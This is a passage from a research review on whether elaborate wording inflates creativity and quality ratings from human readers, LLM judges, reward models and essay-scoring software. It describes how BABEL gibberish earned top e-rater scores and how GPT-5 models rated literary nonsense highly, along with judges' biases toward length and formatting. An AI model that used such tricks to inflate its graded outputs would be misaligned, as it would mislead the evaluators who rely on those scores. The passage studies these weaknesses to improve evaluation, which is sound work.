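The regression supports a narrower conclusion, because the number of different words in a story depends heavily on its length. Among the stories written from "gloom", "payment" and "exist", the human story that the experts rated most creative has 33 words, 29 of them different, while the top-rated AI story has 96 words, 67 of them different. The AI story counts as more complex on this measure because it is longer, even though a smaller share of its words are different (a type-token ratio of 0.70 against 0.88).

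It also has two characters, a setting and an event. A reader could give it credit for those details even if every word were plain. Sentence complexity didn't predict any group's ratings, so the results give no evidence that anyone mistook complex sentences for creativity.

Length also lowered the n-gram diversity scores of the models' stories relative to the human stories, so some of the human lead on that measure may have nothing to do with creativity.

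The regression also pools human and AI stories without controlling for who wrote them, so it could mistake an effect of authorship for an effect of word count. Suppose human stories average 50 different words and AI stories 80, and non-experts give every human story 2.45 and every AI story 3.65. Within each group, using more words doesn't raise the rating. A regression on word count alone would still attribute up to 0.04 points (1.20/30) to each extra word, because the AI stories score higher and are longer on average.

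The results for semantic diversity may reflect a preference for human or AI stories rather than for diversity itself. Models wrote stories that were similar to each other, so high semantic diversity is partly a sign that a person wrote the story. Experts, who preferred human stories, have a coefficient of 0.56 for semantic diversity, while LLM judges, who preferred AI stories, have a coefficient of −0.58.

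Authorship may not explain everything, though. If word count only signaled AI authorship, it should have predicted lower expert ratings, but its coefficient for the experts was close to zero. Semantic diversity may already have accounted for authorship in their case, or the experts may have given some credit for detail. Running the regression separately on the human and AI stories would help settle this.

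The experts' preference is also open to question. There were only two of them, and they may have marked down stories that they recognised as AI. Nobody told them who had written each story, but they guessed correctly 94% of the time. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg found in a study of 1,682 readers that beliefs about authorship can affect ratings. According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026), the readers rated AI stories above human ones, especially when they wrongly believed that a person had written them.

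However, recognising AI writing doesn't always lower its rating. The non-experts in the five-sentence study guessed the author correctly 81% of the time, but as a group they still rated the AI stories as more creative. When explaining their guesses, some described AI stories as "wordy" or full of "pointless adjectives", so at least some of them had noticed the over-elaboration.

LLM judges may also be responding to who wrote a text. Haim, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Forma mentis networks predict creativity ratings of short texts*, used a similar story task and found that GPT-3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 each favoured their own stories. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested whether models could tell who had written a text and who had supplied its ideas. GPT-4o got both right for 27% of documents, and today's leading models for 91%. A new study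 with current models as judges would need to allow for the possibility that recognising the author changes their scores, though this result doesn't prove that it does.

### Rare phrases and creative phrases

A more detailed test looks at single phrases, which removes most of the effect of length. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, studied n-gram novelty, which is how rarely a sequence of words occurs in a huge collection of text. For each word, a program finds the longest run of preceding words that also occurs in the collection, and calculates how often this word comes next:

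P(word) = times the run is followed by this word / times the run occurs

n-gram novelty = (P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here n is the number of words in the phrase. A three-word phrase whose words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 scores 0.001^(−1/3), or 10, the same score it would get if each word were one of ten equally likely choices.

The team paid 26 professional writers to read short passages closely. Half of the 100 passages in the main study came from *New Yorker* fiction, and two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, wrote the rest from summaries of that fiction. The writers judged whether each marked phrase made sense on its own, fitted its context and seemed new. A phrase counted as creative only if it met all three criteria. The main study and a small follow-up on newer models produced 8,618 judgements in total.

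| Phrase | Author | N-gram novelty | Writer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Even when you're here, you're not here" | Person | Low | Creative |
| "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" | Person | Low | Creative |
| "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" | GPT-5 | High | Doesn't fit |
| "each word spoken a thread in the slow weaving of trust" | OLMo-2 | High | Doesn't fit |

The first phrase uses some of the most common words in English. The last phrase seems to mean that people came to trust each other by talking. The writer who rejected it complained that it mixed metaphors.

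An increase of one standard deviation in n-gram novelty, which measures how rare a phrase's wording is, roughly doubled the odds that a writer would call the phrase creative. Even so, writers judged phrases in the rarest quarter uncreative about 91% of the time. Any large group of phrases would be mostly uncreative, though, since the writers called only about 7% of all the phrases new. A quarter of the creative phrases had below-average novelty, so the measure also missed many of them.

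In text by OLMo and OLMo-2, rarer phrases (those with higher n-gram novelty) were less likely to fit their context. The effect was stronger for OLMo-2, the newer and larger model. In the human passages, rarity made no difference to fit. A measure that rewards rare phrases would therefore reward many of these models' mistakes.

The follow-up tested five passages each from GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. The odds of a phrase being judged creative were about half as high for the models as for humans. Ten passages are too few to show whether the models' rare phrases also fit less well, and *New Yorker* fiction is a demanding standard for any writer.

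The Creativity Index turns rarity into a score for a whole text. It measures the share of words that don't belong to any long phrase found on the web, and combines the results for several phrase lengths:

uniqueness at length L = words in no web phrase of L or more words / all words

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, tested the index on three kinds of text. Human film plots scored higher on average than AI ones (0.72 against 0.53). But the index barely distinguished unconventional solutions to practical problems from conventional ones (0.76 against 0.75), and research papers accepted by a conference averaged the same as rejected ones (0.71).

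Even the index's success with film plots is doubtful, because Lu and colleagues labelled all the human plots creative and all the AI plots uncreative. The index may have detected AI authorship, or the stock phrases common in AI writing. Lu and colleagues conclude that it mainly measures lexical diversity, which matters more in fiction than in a research paper, where a new idea may be expressed in standard phrases.

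### Readers who weren't impressed by unusual wording

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) tested newer models in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*. They took 100 human-written stories from an online writing forum and had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 write another 100. A group of 115 people, including students and academics, gave 441 sets of ratings without knowing who had written the stories.

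These readers found the human and AI stories about equally creative, with average ratings of 3.16 and 3.27. They rated the AI stories significantly higher on only two of eleven qualities, authenticity and elaboration. Elaboration here means richness of detail and development, which is a strength, unlike over-elaboration.

The readers' creativity ratings had a correlation of just 0.07 with the Creativity Index, which measures unusual wording, and a weak negative correlation with a length-corrected measure of lexical diversity. They rated stories with more predictable wording slightly higher, especially for effectiveness. This counts against the idea that ordinary readers routinely mistake complex vocabulary for creativity.

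The study could easily have missed a modest effect, though. Each story had only about two ratings, and individual taste can hide a correlation when so few people rate each text. 91% of the readers were native Italian speakers and the stories were available in Italian translation, so many may never have read the English words that the programs measured.

The LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B, gave every AI story 5 out of 5 for creativity and the human stories an average of 4.90. Its creativity scores were most closely linked to its elaboration scores, while the readers' creativity ratings were more closely linked to qualities such as novelty, originality and surprise. This fits the earlier finding that LLM judges give fuller stories higher scores. But the judge's scores were so close to the maximum that a few stories could determine which link was strongest. The judge is also an older and weaker model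 than the ones that wrote the AI stories.

Newer models can do better when the question is narrower. When Saakyan and colleagues had GPT-5 pick out the novel phrases in a passage, its choices matched the professional writers' far better than random choices did. In a separate set of story pairs, experts tended to prefer the passage in which GPT-5 had found more novel phrases relative to length. The model was much worse at finding phrases that didn't fit their context, the skill needed to tell a creative phrase from a merely strange one.

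### Liking a story and finding it kitschy

People may also prefer AI stories because they are easy to enjoy. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) argues that language models produce kitsch, work that looks like art but aims at mass appeal. Kitsch relies on familiar emotions and a competent, conventional style, so the audience can take it in without effort.

Researchers collected ten winning stories from a competition for very short fiction and had GPT-4o write a new story from the premise of each. In the main study, 101 people each chose one of four definitions of kitsch. They then read pairs of stories and said which was kitschier and which they enjoyed more.

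| Chosen definition of kitsch | People | Judgements that the AI story was kitschier |
|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 35 | 85.1% |
| Easy to read and understand | 17 | 70.6% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% |
| Niche taste | 27 | 42.2% |
| All | 101 | 59.5% |

Readers enjoyed the AI story more in 67% of comparisons, and this preference was similar whichever definition of kitsch they had chosen. Those who defined kitsch as easy reading preferred the AI story 80% of the time when they thought it was the kitschier one, compared with 52% when they thought the human story was. People can evidently see that a story is conventional or sentimental and like it anyway, so a high enjoyment rating doesn't prove that they mistook it for original work.

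The result depends on what people mean by kitsch. Nearly half chose one of the last two definitions, neither of which matches the usual academic one, and these people more often called the human story kitschier. The study also used only ten pairs and one model, and it didn't measure complexity.

Readers could like AI stories because the stories are easy and also reward complexity, if the ease comes from the plot and the complexity from the wording. The story about the orb, for example, has plenty of ornate detail, which may make it seem rich, but its mysterious stranger and magical object are so familiar that the reader always knows what is going on. No study here tests this explanation directly. A test would need plain and ornate versions of the same story that match in plot and length.

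### When experts prefer AI prose

Expert readers don't always prefer human writing, and their preferences can change. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers, nearly all from leading creative-writing programmes, imitate well-known authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task with the same instructions and sample passages. The 28 writers and 131 other readers then compared the human and AI versions without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work.

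The experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs, while the other readers preferred it in only 44.0%. Chakrabarty and Dhillon then trained versions of GPT-4o on the books of 30 of the authors. After this training, the experts preferred the AI passage in 62.2% of pairs and the other readers in 68.9%.

The reversal suggests that the experts' earlier preference came from the prose itself rather than a fixed ability to spot a machine. Chakrabarty and Dhillon think the extra training may have removed clichés, awkward phrases and overly ornate language, but they didn't test which change made the difference. Their explanation would fit the idea that experts penalise over-elaboration. However, the extra training also gave the model far more of each author's work to learn from, which could have improved its imitation in many other ways.

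The two groups also gave different reasons. Experts wrote about narrative voice, imagery and character, and criticised repetition and overwriting. The other readers more often praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. One of them complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for them. The readers were judging the quality of the writing, not its creativity, but their reasons give little support to the idea that untrained readers are drawn to difficult prose for its own sake.

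## Can elaborate nonsense fool automated graders?

Yes, essay-scoring software has given top marks to computer-generated gibberish, and several of OpenAI's GPT-5 models have rated near-meaningless phrases highly for literary quality. It is harder to tell how much the elaborate wording contributed, because much of the gibberish was also long and looked well organised. When researchers altered only the vocabulary of ordinary essays or literary passages, the scores hardly changed.

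Nonsense is useful for testing graders because it has no depth at all, so any credit it earns must come from its form.

### How software scored essays before language models

Automated essay scoring began in the 1960s with Ellis Page, who accepted that a computer couldn't judge a student's choice of words directly. But it could count words missing from a list of common ones, and students who choose words well probably use more such words. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) argues that the field has hardly progressed beyond this idea, and compares it to judging how well-read people are by the books in their house, when anyone can buy books by the foot.

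The best-known scoring program is e-rater, from the Educational Testing Service (ETS). ETS uses it alongside human markers on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for admission to graduate school. E-rater measures about a dozen features of an essay and combines them in a weighted sum:

predicted score = w₀ + w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

ETS sets the weights (w) so that the predictions come as close as possible to the marks people gave to a large collection of student essays. The main features, as Perelman and Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, describe them, are:

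| Quality | What e-rater measures |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | How rare the words are, and how many letters they have |
| Development and organisation | The number of paragraphs and their length |
| Correctness | Errors in grammar, usage and mechanics that the program can detect |
| Sentence variety | The range of sentence structures |

The two vocabulary features are measures of lexical sophistication. Neither depends on whether a word makes sense where the student put it.

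### Gibberish with top marks

In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates built the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language (BABEL) Generator to test whether a meaningless essay could score well. The user enters one to three keywords, and BABEL writes an essay of about 500 words. According to Cahill and colleagues, it builds on the Dada Engine, which generates random text from grammatical rules.

BABEL's sentence patterns are easy to recognise. One essay begins "Vacation has not, and in all likelihood never will be trite", and another uses the same pattern to deny that careers will ever be "compassionate, gratuitous, and disciplinary". BABEL fills the patterns with long, rare words, some loosely related to the keywords. An essay about a theatre contains the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

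This sentence has no plain meaning to recover, unlike the inflated one about exercise. Cahill and colleagues make the same point by simplifying another BABEL sentence, "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" Their simpler version, "Why is holiday so rowdy to greed?", is just as meaningless.

Perelman submitted BABEL essays to a website that offered practice GRE tests marked by e-rater. He made longer essays by generating two from the same keywords and randomly mixing their paragraphs. His *BABEL Generator* web page lists the scores of 38 essays, 19 for each of the exam's two writing tasks. On a scale from 1 to 6, the essays that argued for a position averaged 5.4 and those that analysed someone else's argument averaged 5.3. None scored below 4, although the site gave a zero to another essay that exceeded the word limit. The top-scoring essays were gibberish but received praise for their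 "well-focused, well-organized analysis".

Sorting the 38 essays by length shows that rare words weren't the only reason for these scores:

| Length in words | Essays | Average score | Essays that scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 481–558 | 5 | 4.2 | 0 |
| 621–946 | 12 | 5.2 | 2 |
| 955–998 | 21 | 5.7 | 14 |

BABEL generates the same kind of prose at any length, so length probably accounts for most of the 1.5-point difference between the shortest and longest essays. Good writing can also score low because it is short. Some early scoring programs gave Abraham Lincoln's 271-word Gettysburg Address only 2s and 3s.

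Even the short BABEL essays usually earned a 4, but they had tidy paragraphs and varied sentences as well as rare words. An earlier ETS experiment tested the effect of vocabulary more directly. Cahill and colleagues report that when researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in real GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, 80% to 90% of the essays kept the same score. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. The experiment suggests that a few fancy words make little difference to the score, but replacing many more could still have a larger effect.

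BABEL essays also earned high scores from three other scoring programs. Perelman's team couldn't test a fourth, from Pearson, because the company refused access.

### A filter for BABEL essays

Cahill and colleagues at ETS then repeated the test on a much larger scale, generating more than 100,000 BABEL essays in response to 100 exam questions. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 and didn't flag any as suspicious. A 2016 version, which also measured coherence, gave somewhat lower scores, but the researchers still considered them much higher than the essays deserved.

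A student who submitted such an essay on the real GRE probably wouldn't have benefited. At the time, a person also marked every essay, and if the two scores differed too much, a second person marked it and ETS dropped e-rater's score. The weakness matters more on practice sites and in any exam without human markers.

Cahill and colleagues built a filter from the same features that e-rater used for scoring. They first measured how different BABEL essays were from student essays on each feature, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic:

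D = largest value of |share of BABEL essays at or below x − share of student essays at or below x|

Here x is any possible value of the feature. Suppose every student essay scores 60 or less for rare vocabulary and every BABEL essay scores more than 60. At x = 60, the shares are 0% and 100%, so D is 1, which means the two groups don't overlap. In the ETS data, D for vocabulary was 1.00 on all five writing tasks.

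BABEL's vocabulary was unlike anything in the student essays, but a weighted sum includes no check for implausible values. If rare words have a positive weight, even rarer words add more points. The filter, however, learned which combinations of values were typical of BABEL, so it could identify BABEL's essays by the same features that had raised their scores.

The filter correctly classified all 41,260 essays in its test, about half of them from BABEL. It then flagged 90 of 434,656 essays from real exams, according to the paper's detailed results (the figure of 76 in its abstract covers only one of the five tasks). Human markers had given all but one of the 90 the lowest mark or no mark.

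One flagged essay looks like a real student's attempt at over-elaboration. The writer refers to the "perusing" section of the exam, apparently meaning the reading section, and complains that a flatworm has no "characteristic predators", presumably meaning natural predators. A person or program seems to have replaced ordinary words with synonyms one at a time.

### Did the filter solve the problem?

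In his 2020 reply, Perelman argued that ETS had solved a problem that didn't exist, because no student could run BABEL during an exam. Students can, however, memorise rare words and inflate their essays, and he expected the filter to miss that. He also pointed out that the filter didn't change the scores. On a task that asked students to compare two sources, the 2016 version of e-rater still gave almost every BABEL essay a 5.

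Cahill and colleagues accept part of this criticism, acknowledging that BABEL is an extreme case and easier to detect than an essay that mixes a little nonsense with reasonable text. They also tested a more general method, which measures how well an essay's words belong together by averaging the cosine similarity (the closeness of meaning used earlier to score stories) between all pairs of content words. BABEL essays averaged 0.093 and students' opinion essays 0.132, with very little overlap. But on the task about two sources, the students averaged only 0.103, and many of their essays scored no higher than BABEL's.

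This measure addresses the flaw more directly than the filter does, but it would still miss most ordinary padding, because an essay can stay on one subject throughout and say almost nothing about it.

Perelman is right that detecting one kind of gibberish doesn't make the underlying score a better measure of writing. It is less clear how much students gain from the flaw. On one GRE task, e-rater scored essays from mainland China on average more than half a point higher than human markers did. There are two suggested explanations, and neither depends on rare words. ETS researchers suggested that some students had memorised polished passages at coaching schools, which a person might recognise as slightly off topic. Perelman suggests another reason, that e-rater misses about half of all errors with "a" and "the".

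### Literary nonsense and GPT-5

Besides counting rare words, a language model can usually explain what a sentence means, so it should be able to tell when a sentence means nothing. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested whether OpenAI's models use this ability when they judge writing. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a news agency report from March 2026, describes his experiments.

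Heilig began with three plain sentences: "The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera." Later versions added words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and became increasingly far-fetched. Heilig asked GPT models to rate them out of 10 for literary quality, and repeated the tests many times on models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4.

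The models consistently gave nonsense higher ratings, even with their reasoning features switched on. GPT gave a high rating to one of the most extreme examples, which begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash" and ends "Photons whispering prayers". Götterdämmerung is the twilight of the gods, and a cryptographic hash is a code computed from a piece of data, so the opening literally says that a mythical event's body bled through a code. The passage no longer mentions the man, the street or the rain from the plain text. It has 17 words and the plain text has 14, so length can't explain much of its high rating, although it could with BABEL.

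The news report doesn't give the ratings, so it doesn't show whether the models preferred the nonsense slightly or strongly. Asking about literary quality may also have encouraged that preference. Some admired poetry makes little literal sense, so a model judging literary quality might reward strangeness that it would criticise in a report.

Heilig also added nonsense to arguments and asked GPT to evaluate them, which is closer to a test of whether elaborate wording can disguise weak reasoning. The nonsense could make GPT's evaluations either more or less favourable, so adding it isn't a reliable way to get a better one.

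After Heilig published details of a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed that some of GPT's responses described his test phrases as a "literary experiment". He suspects that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. The phrases could also have entered its training data when he published them. Either way, recognising particular phrases has the same limitation as the ETS filter, because new nonsense may still get a high rating. Heilig still found the effect in versions up to GPT-5.4, but OpenAI has since released newer models.

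Henry Shevlin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge who wasn't involved, told the news agency that nonsense can "short circuit" a model's judgement. He wasn't sure that people are very different, since almost any form of intelligence has blind spots. He was concerned about using models with little human oversight, for example to review papers for academic journals. Heilig also worries about AI development, where models often judge one another's work and could pass a preference for nonsense on to later versions.

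### When neither text has obvious mistakes

Nonsense is an extreme test, and graders more often have to choose between two competent texts. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), by researchers at ByteDance and M-A-P, reports the results of WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark built for this situation.

The team had 20 language models respond to creative-writing prompts and removed responses with serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators rated the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The team kept a pair of responses only if at least two of three annotators favoured the same one, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths weren't too different. This left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs.

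| Type of grader | Models tested | Average agreement with annotators | Best result in one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward models | 4 | 52.7% | 62.6% |
| Reward models that reason before scoring | 3 | about 65% | 81.8% |
| LLM judges | 14 | 53.9% | 68.7% |

Guessing would give 50%, so most graders were of little use for choosing the better piece of writing once the obvious mistakes were gone. A grader that can't identify good writing may be more likely to reward grand vocabulary, and reward models had already done badly at predicting people's dislike of jargon. But the benchmark doesn't measure how elaborate the texts are, so it can't show that the graders chose the more elaborate one. The annotators may also have sometimes preferred the more elaborate text, since their criteria included "linguistic elegance".

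Reasoning alone doesn't guarantee that a reward model judges well. The paper presents reasoning as a big advantage and reports that reward models with it achieved 81.8%, but that was one model's score on the English pairs. The same model scored 73.3% on the Chinese pairs, and the other two reasoning models scored between 50.3% and 62.6%.

Some of the other figures need caution too. Two ordinary reward models have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error, although leaving out one of the models would only raise the group's average to 53.5%. The paper also emphasizes differences between genres, such as one model's 18.2% on Chinese poetry and another's 81.8%. Nearly all the scores in that category are multiples of 1/11, so these two probably represent two and nine correct answers out of 11. The texts were also only roughly matched for length, since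 the preferred English texts varied in length about three times as much as the rejected ones.

### Judges don't all reward the same things

Wu and Aji, among others, had reported that LLM judges favour longer answers. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found that this depends on the judge. He wrote 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, so the right verdict was a tie. He also made pairs with the same content in plain text and in markdown, which adds formatting such as headings and bullet points. For both tests, he calculated:

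bias = share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer − share for the other answer

A score of 0 means no overall preference, and 1 means that the judge always chose the longer or formatted answer.

| Judge | Bias towards longer answers | Bias towards markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
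| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the concise answers, but only by a net six pairs out of 50. In a separate test, Soumik cut some answers short so that the longer answer was also more complete. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so they could recognise missing content, even though three of them also rewarded extra words that added nothing.

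Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown, choosing the formatted version between 73% and 97% of the time. Two people who judged 30 of the same pairs chose it 57% of the time on average. Soumik calls this style bias, but it concerns layout, and none of his tests made the vocabulary or sentences more complicated.

Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, tested vocabulary by making good prose worse. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 gave scores out of 10 to five well-known literary passages and to versions with one feature weakened. On average over five runs, simplifying the vocabulary lowered a passage's score by 0.41 points, replacing the author's voice with a generic one lowered it by 2.3, and simplifying the structure lowered it by 2.8. Weakening everything together lowered it by 5.6. Another reasoning model, QwQ, showed the same broad pattern.

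In Moëll's collection of 30 texts, from novels to forum posts, complexity didn't guarantee a high score. News reports were the hardest to read, with a Flesch-Kincaid grade level of 12.2, but DeepSeek R1 gave them 6 out of 10. The literary passages had a grade level of 7.2 and scored between 8 and 10.

These results don't necessarily contradict Heilig's, because the experiments changed the texts in opposite directions. Heilig added strange words to a plain text, whereas Moëll replaced words with plainer ones in prose that was often fairly simple already. A model could give a text a higher score for containing "eschaton" and still not lower a novelist's score when the vocabulary becomes a little plainer. The two researchers also tested different companies' models.

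The small effect of vocabulary in Moëll's study may have another cause. DeepSeek R1 named the author or title of four of the five literary texts in the collection, and it may still recognise a famous passage after the words are simplified. If the model was partly scoring the author's reputation, the simplified version would still benefit from it. Voice also mattered much more for some writers than others. Changing it lowered Virginia Woolf's score by 5.7 points and George Orwell's by only 0.4, so averages over five passages may not apply to other prose.

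### Correcting scores for style

Evaluators who know that a judge favours some feature can try to remove its effect from the results. Soumik mentions one such correction, the length-controlled win rate, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024. It estimates how often a model would win if its answers were the same length as its rival's. In simplified form, the calculation is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = q + b × extra length

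Here p is the chance that the judge picks the model's answer, q is the model's advantage at equal length, and b is the judge's preference for length.

Suppose a chatbot's answers are always longer than its rival's. It wins 65% of comparisons when its answer is 100 words longer and 73% when it is 200 words longer. On the left side of the formula, these win rates become about 0.6 and 1.0, so each extra 100 words adds 0.4. Subtracting another 0.4 gives 0.2 at equal length, which converts back to a win rate of 55%, so most of the chatbot's apparent lead came from writing more.

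The 55% is only an estimate. None of the comparisons in this example involved answers of equal length, so the calculation assumes that the trend continues outside the data. The correction can also remove credit for useful content. If a longer answer wins because it includes a warning that the shorter one leaves out, the correction removes credit for the warning along with the filler.

Anything the formula doesn't measure stays in q. If the judge also liked the chatbot's jargon, and this added 0.2 to the left side, the jargon would account for the whole remaining lead and the two models would be equally good. A length correction would do little about Heilig's phrases, which were about the same length as the plain text.

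Evaluators could add word rarity or a Flesch score to the formula in the same way. This should reduce the advantage of an answer like "hemodynamic homeostasis", but it would also penalise a necessary term like "zero-voltage switching" and do little about compression.

Another approach is to change how the judge reaches its verdict. Soumik had judges score two answers for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, and explain their thinking before choosing between them. Each judge did this twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and differing verdicts counted as a tie. On 400 comparisons that people had already judged, this raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with the human verdicts by 11.5 percentage points, to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5 points, to 71%. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were smaller and could have been due to chance.

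Agreement with people is an imperfect target for automated graders, since people may also reward style. GPT-4o's lenient marking of the Polish exam showed that detailed criteria don't ensure that a grader checks the substance.

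## How do human readers respond to needlessly complex prose?

When researchers change only the wording of a text, readers usually think less of the complex version and remember less of it. The main exception is an experiment in which management professors thought less of research when they read it in simpler words. Some famous studies that seem to show people admiring what they can't understand are weaker evidence about wording than their reputation suggests, because they tested an entertaining speaker or meaningless sentences.

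### Long words and the writer's intelligence

Many writers expect complexity to help them. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) reports a poll of 110 Stanford undergraduates in which 86.4% admitted using complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. Nearly two-thirds used a thesaurus for the same purpose.

Writers have some reason to think complex wording will impress readers. People with large vocabularies tend to score higher on intelligence tests. Readers may also assume that writers are being as clear as they can, and conclude that a difficult text contains difficult ideas. Someone who has struggled through a page also has a motive to believe it was worth the effort.

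Oppenheimer tested the effect of longer words on readers of application essays for graduate study in English literature. He took excerpts from six essays and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with the longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus that fit the meaning. In a milder version, he replaced every third such word. Each of 71 students read one excerpt, accepted or rejected the applicant, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Ratings counted as positive for acceptances and negative for rejections, giving scores from −7 to 7. The original essays averaged 0.67, the milder versions −0.17 and the full versions −2.1. Longer words didn't help either the weak essays or the strong ones.

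A thesaurus often supplies a slightly wrong word, so the altered essays may have scored badly because they were clumsy. Oppenheimer therefore compared two published translations of a paragraph by René Descartes, one more complex than the other. He also took the sociology dissertation abstract with the most long words from a set of 25 and replaced its words of nine or more letters with short synonyms. Readers of the simplified abstract thought its author was more intelligent, which suggests that mechanical replacement was not the problem.

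| What made the text harder | Readers | Rating | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long synonyms in an application essay | 71 | Admission, −7 to 7 | 0.67 | −2.1 |
| A more complex translation, with Descartes named | 39 for both translation tests | Intelligence, 1 to 7 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| A more complex translation, with no author named | 39 for both translation tests | Intelligence, 1 to 7 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
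| The original long words in a dissertation abstract | 85 | Intelligence, 1 to 7 | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| An awkward font | 51 | Intelligence, 1 to 7 | 4.50 | 4.04 |
| A printer low on toner | 27 | Intelligence, 1 to 7 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

Oppenheimer explains this response by processing fluency, the ease with which a reader takes in a text. He argues that readers notice when a text is hard to read and judge its author less favorably. In the essay experiment, the correlation between complexity and admission score was −0.24, and it shrank to −0.14 after Oppenheimer controlled for how difficult readers found the excerpt. Difficulty therefore seemed to account for much of the effect. In the translation and dissertation experiments, the same analysis gave results in the same direction, but they were not statistically significant.

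The last two experiments made a text harder to read without changing a word. An awkward font lowered the author's rating, as the fluency explanation predicts, but faint print from a printer low on toner raised it. Oppenheimer thinks that readers saw at once that the printer was to blame, tried to ignore the difficulty and overcorrected. This doesn't fit well with the font experiment, where the students he interviewed blamed the experimenter rather than the author, even though the author's rating fell. The toner result comes from only 27 people, so it may be due to chance.

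Some of the individual results are also weaker than the paper suggests. It reports the drop in admission scores as significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 5% of the time, but the test statistic it gives (F = 2.46) corresponds to about 9%. The differences for the translations and the font are significant only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility of an effect in the other direction. Still, the three experiments on wording agree despite using different texts and different ways of altering them, so together they are better evidence than any one alone.

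All the readers were Stanford students, who could probably work out what the long words meant. Oppenheimer warns that other readers might react differently, and that a long word may impress people when it is the right one.

### What readers remember from a contract

A memory test measures how much of the content readers took in, whereas ratings record only their impression of the text. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022), in *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, analysed about 10 million words and found that contracts have unusually high proportions of rare jargon, passive verbs, non-standard capitals and centre-embedded clauses, which interrupt the sentence around them. They then tested 184 people's memory of excerpts with and without these features.

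MIT News' *Objection* gives the example of a sentence about severance pay in which a 22-word definition in brackets separates the subject, "any payment or benefit by the Company", from the verb, "would be subject to excise tax". The plainer version defines the term after the sentence, with no change in meaning. The Claude reply about a guitar had the same fault on a smaller scale.

Removing these interruptions improved understanding and recall the most. Replacing rare words with common ones, such as "lessee" with "tenant", also helped. Passive verbs and capitals made no difference, although style guides often object to the passive. Counting every unusual feature of a text would therefore overstate how hard it is to read.

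The team later gave the same tasks to more than 100 lawyers. MIT News' *Even lawyers don’t like legalese* reports how much each group remembered:

| Readers | Legalese | Plain English |
|---|---|---|
| Non-lawyers | about 38% | 45–50% |
| Lawyers | about 45% | more than 50% |

Lawyers did better than non-lawyers with both versions, but the plain wording helped them too. Non-lawyers who read the plain version remembered about as much as lawyers who read the legalese. An earlier experiment by the group, *What did I sign?*, similarly found no sign that legalese hindered people with more language experience any less.

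These results are this section's best evidence that complex wording can be strictly needless, because the plainer version kept the content and readers took in more of it. The claim that specialised concepts aren't to blame is harder to accept in full. Even with plain wording, non-lawyers missed at least half the content. Some of that must be ordinary forgetting, but some may come from unfamiliar legal ideas.

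A second group of more than 100 lawyers rated the plain contracts as better overall, equally enforceable and more acceptable to clients, and were more willing to hire the people who wrote them. Ken Adams, who wrote a manual on contract drafting, argues in Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese* that the study's legalese was too extreme to represent real contracts. One extract used "scienter" (knowledge of wrongdoing), which appeared in only 13 of the contracts companies filed with the US securities regulator over 60 days, while "negligence" appeared in 3,742. Adams considers the "simple" version ordinary legalese. If he is right, the lawyers were rejecting an exaggerated form of their usual style, and the study may overstate how much they would welcome truly plain contracts.

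The team favours the explanation that lawyers still write legalese because they copy old contracts. In *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Legal Complexity*, Martínez (2024) suggests that laws are written in a convoluted style because unusual structures signal the law's authority. People wrote in a more convoluted way when asked to draft an official law than when asked to draft an unofficial legal text with equally complex content. Like the Stanford students with their thesauruses, they seem to have used complexity to make an impression, even if it made the text harder to read.

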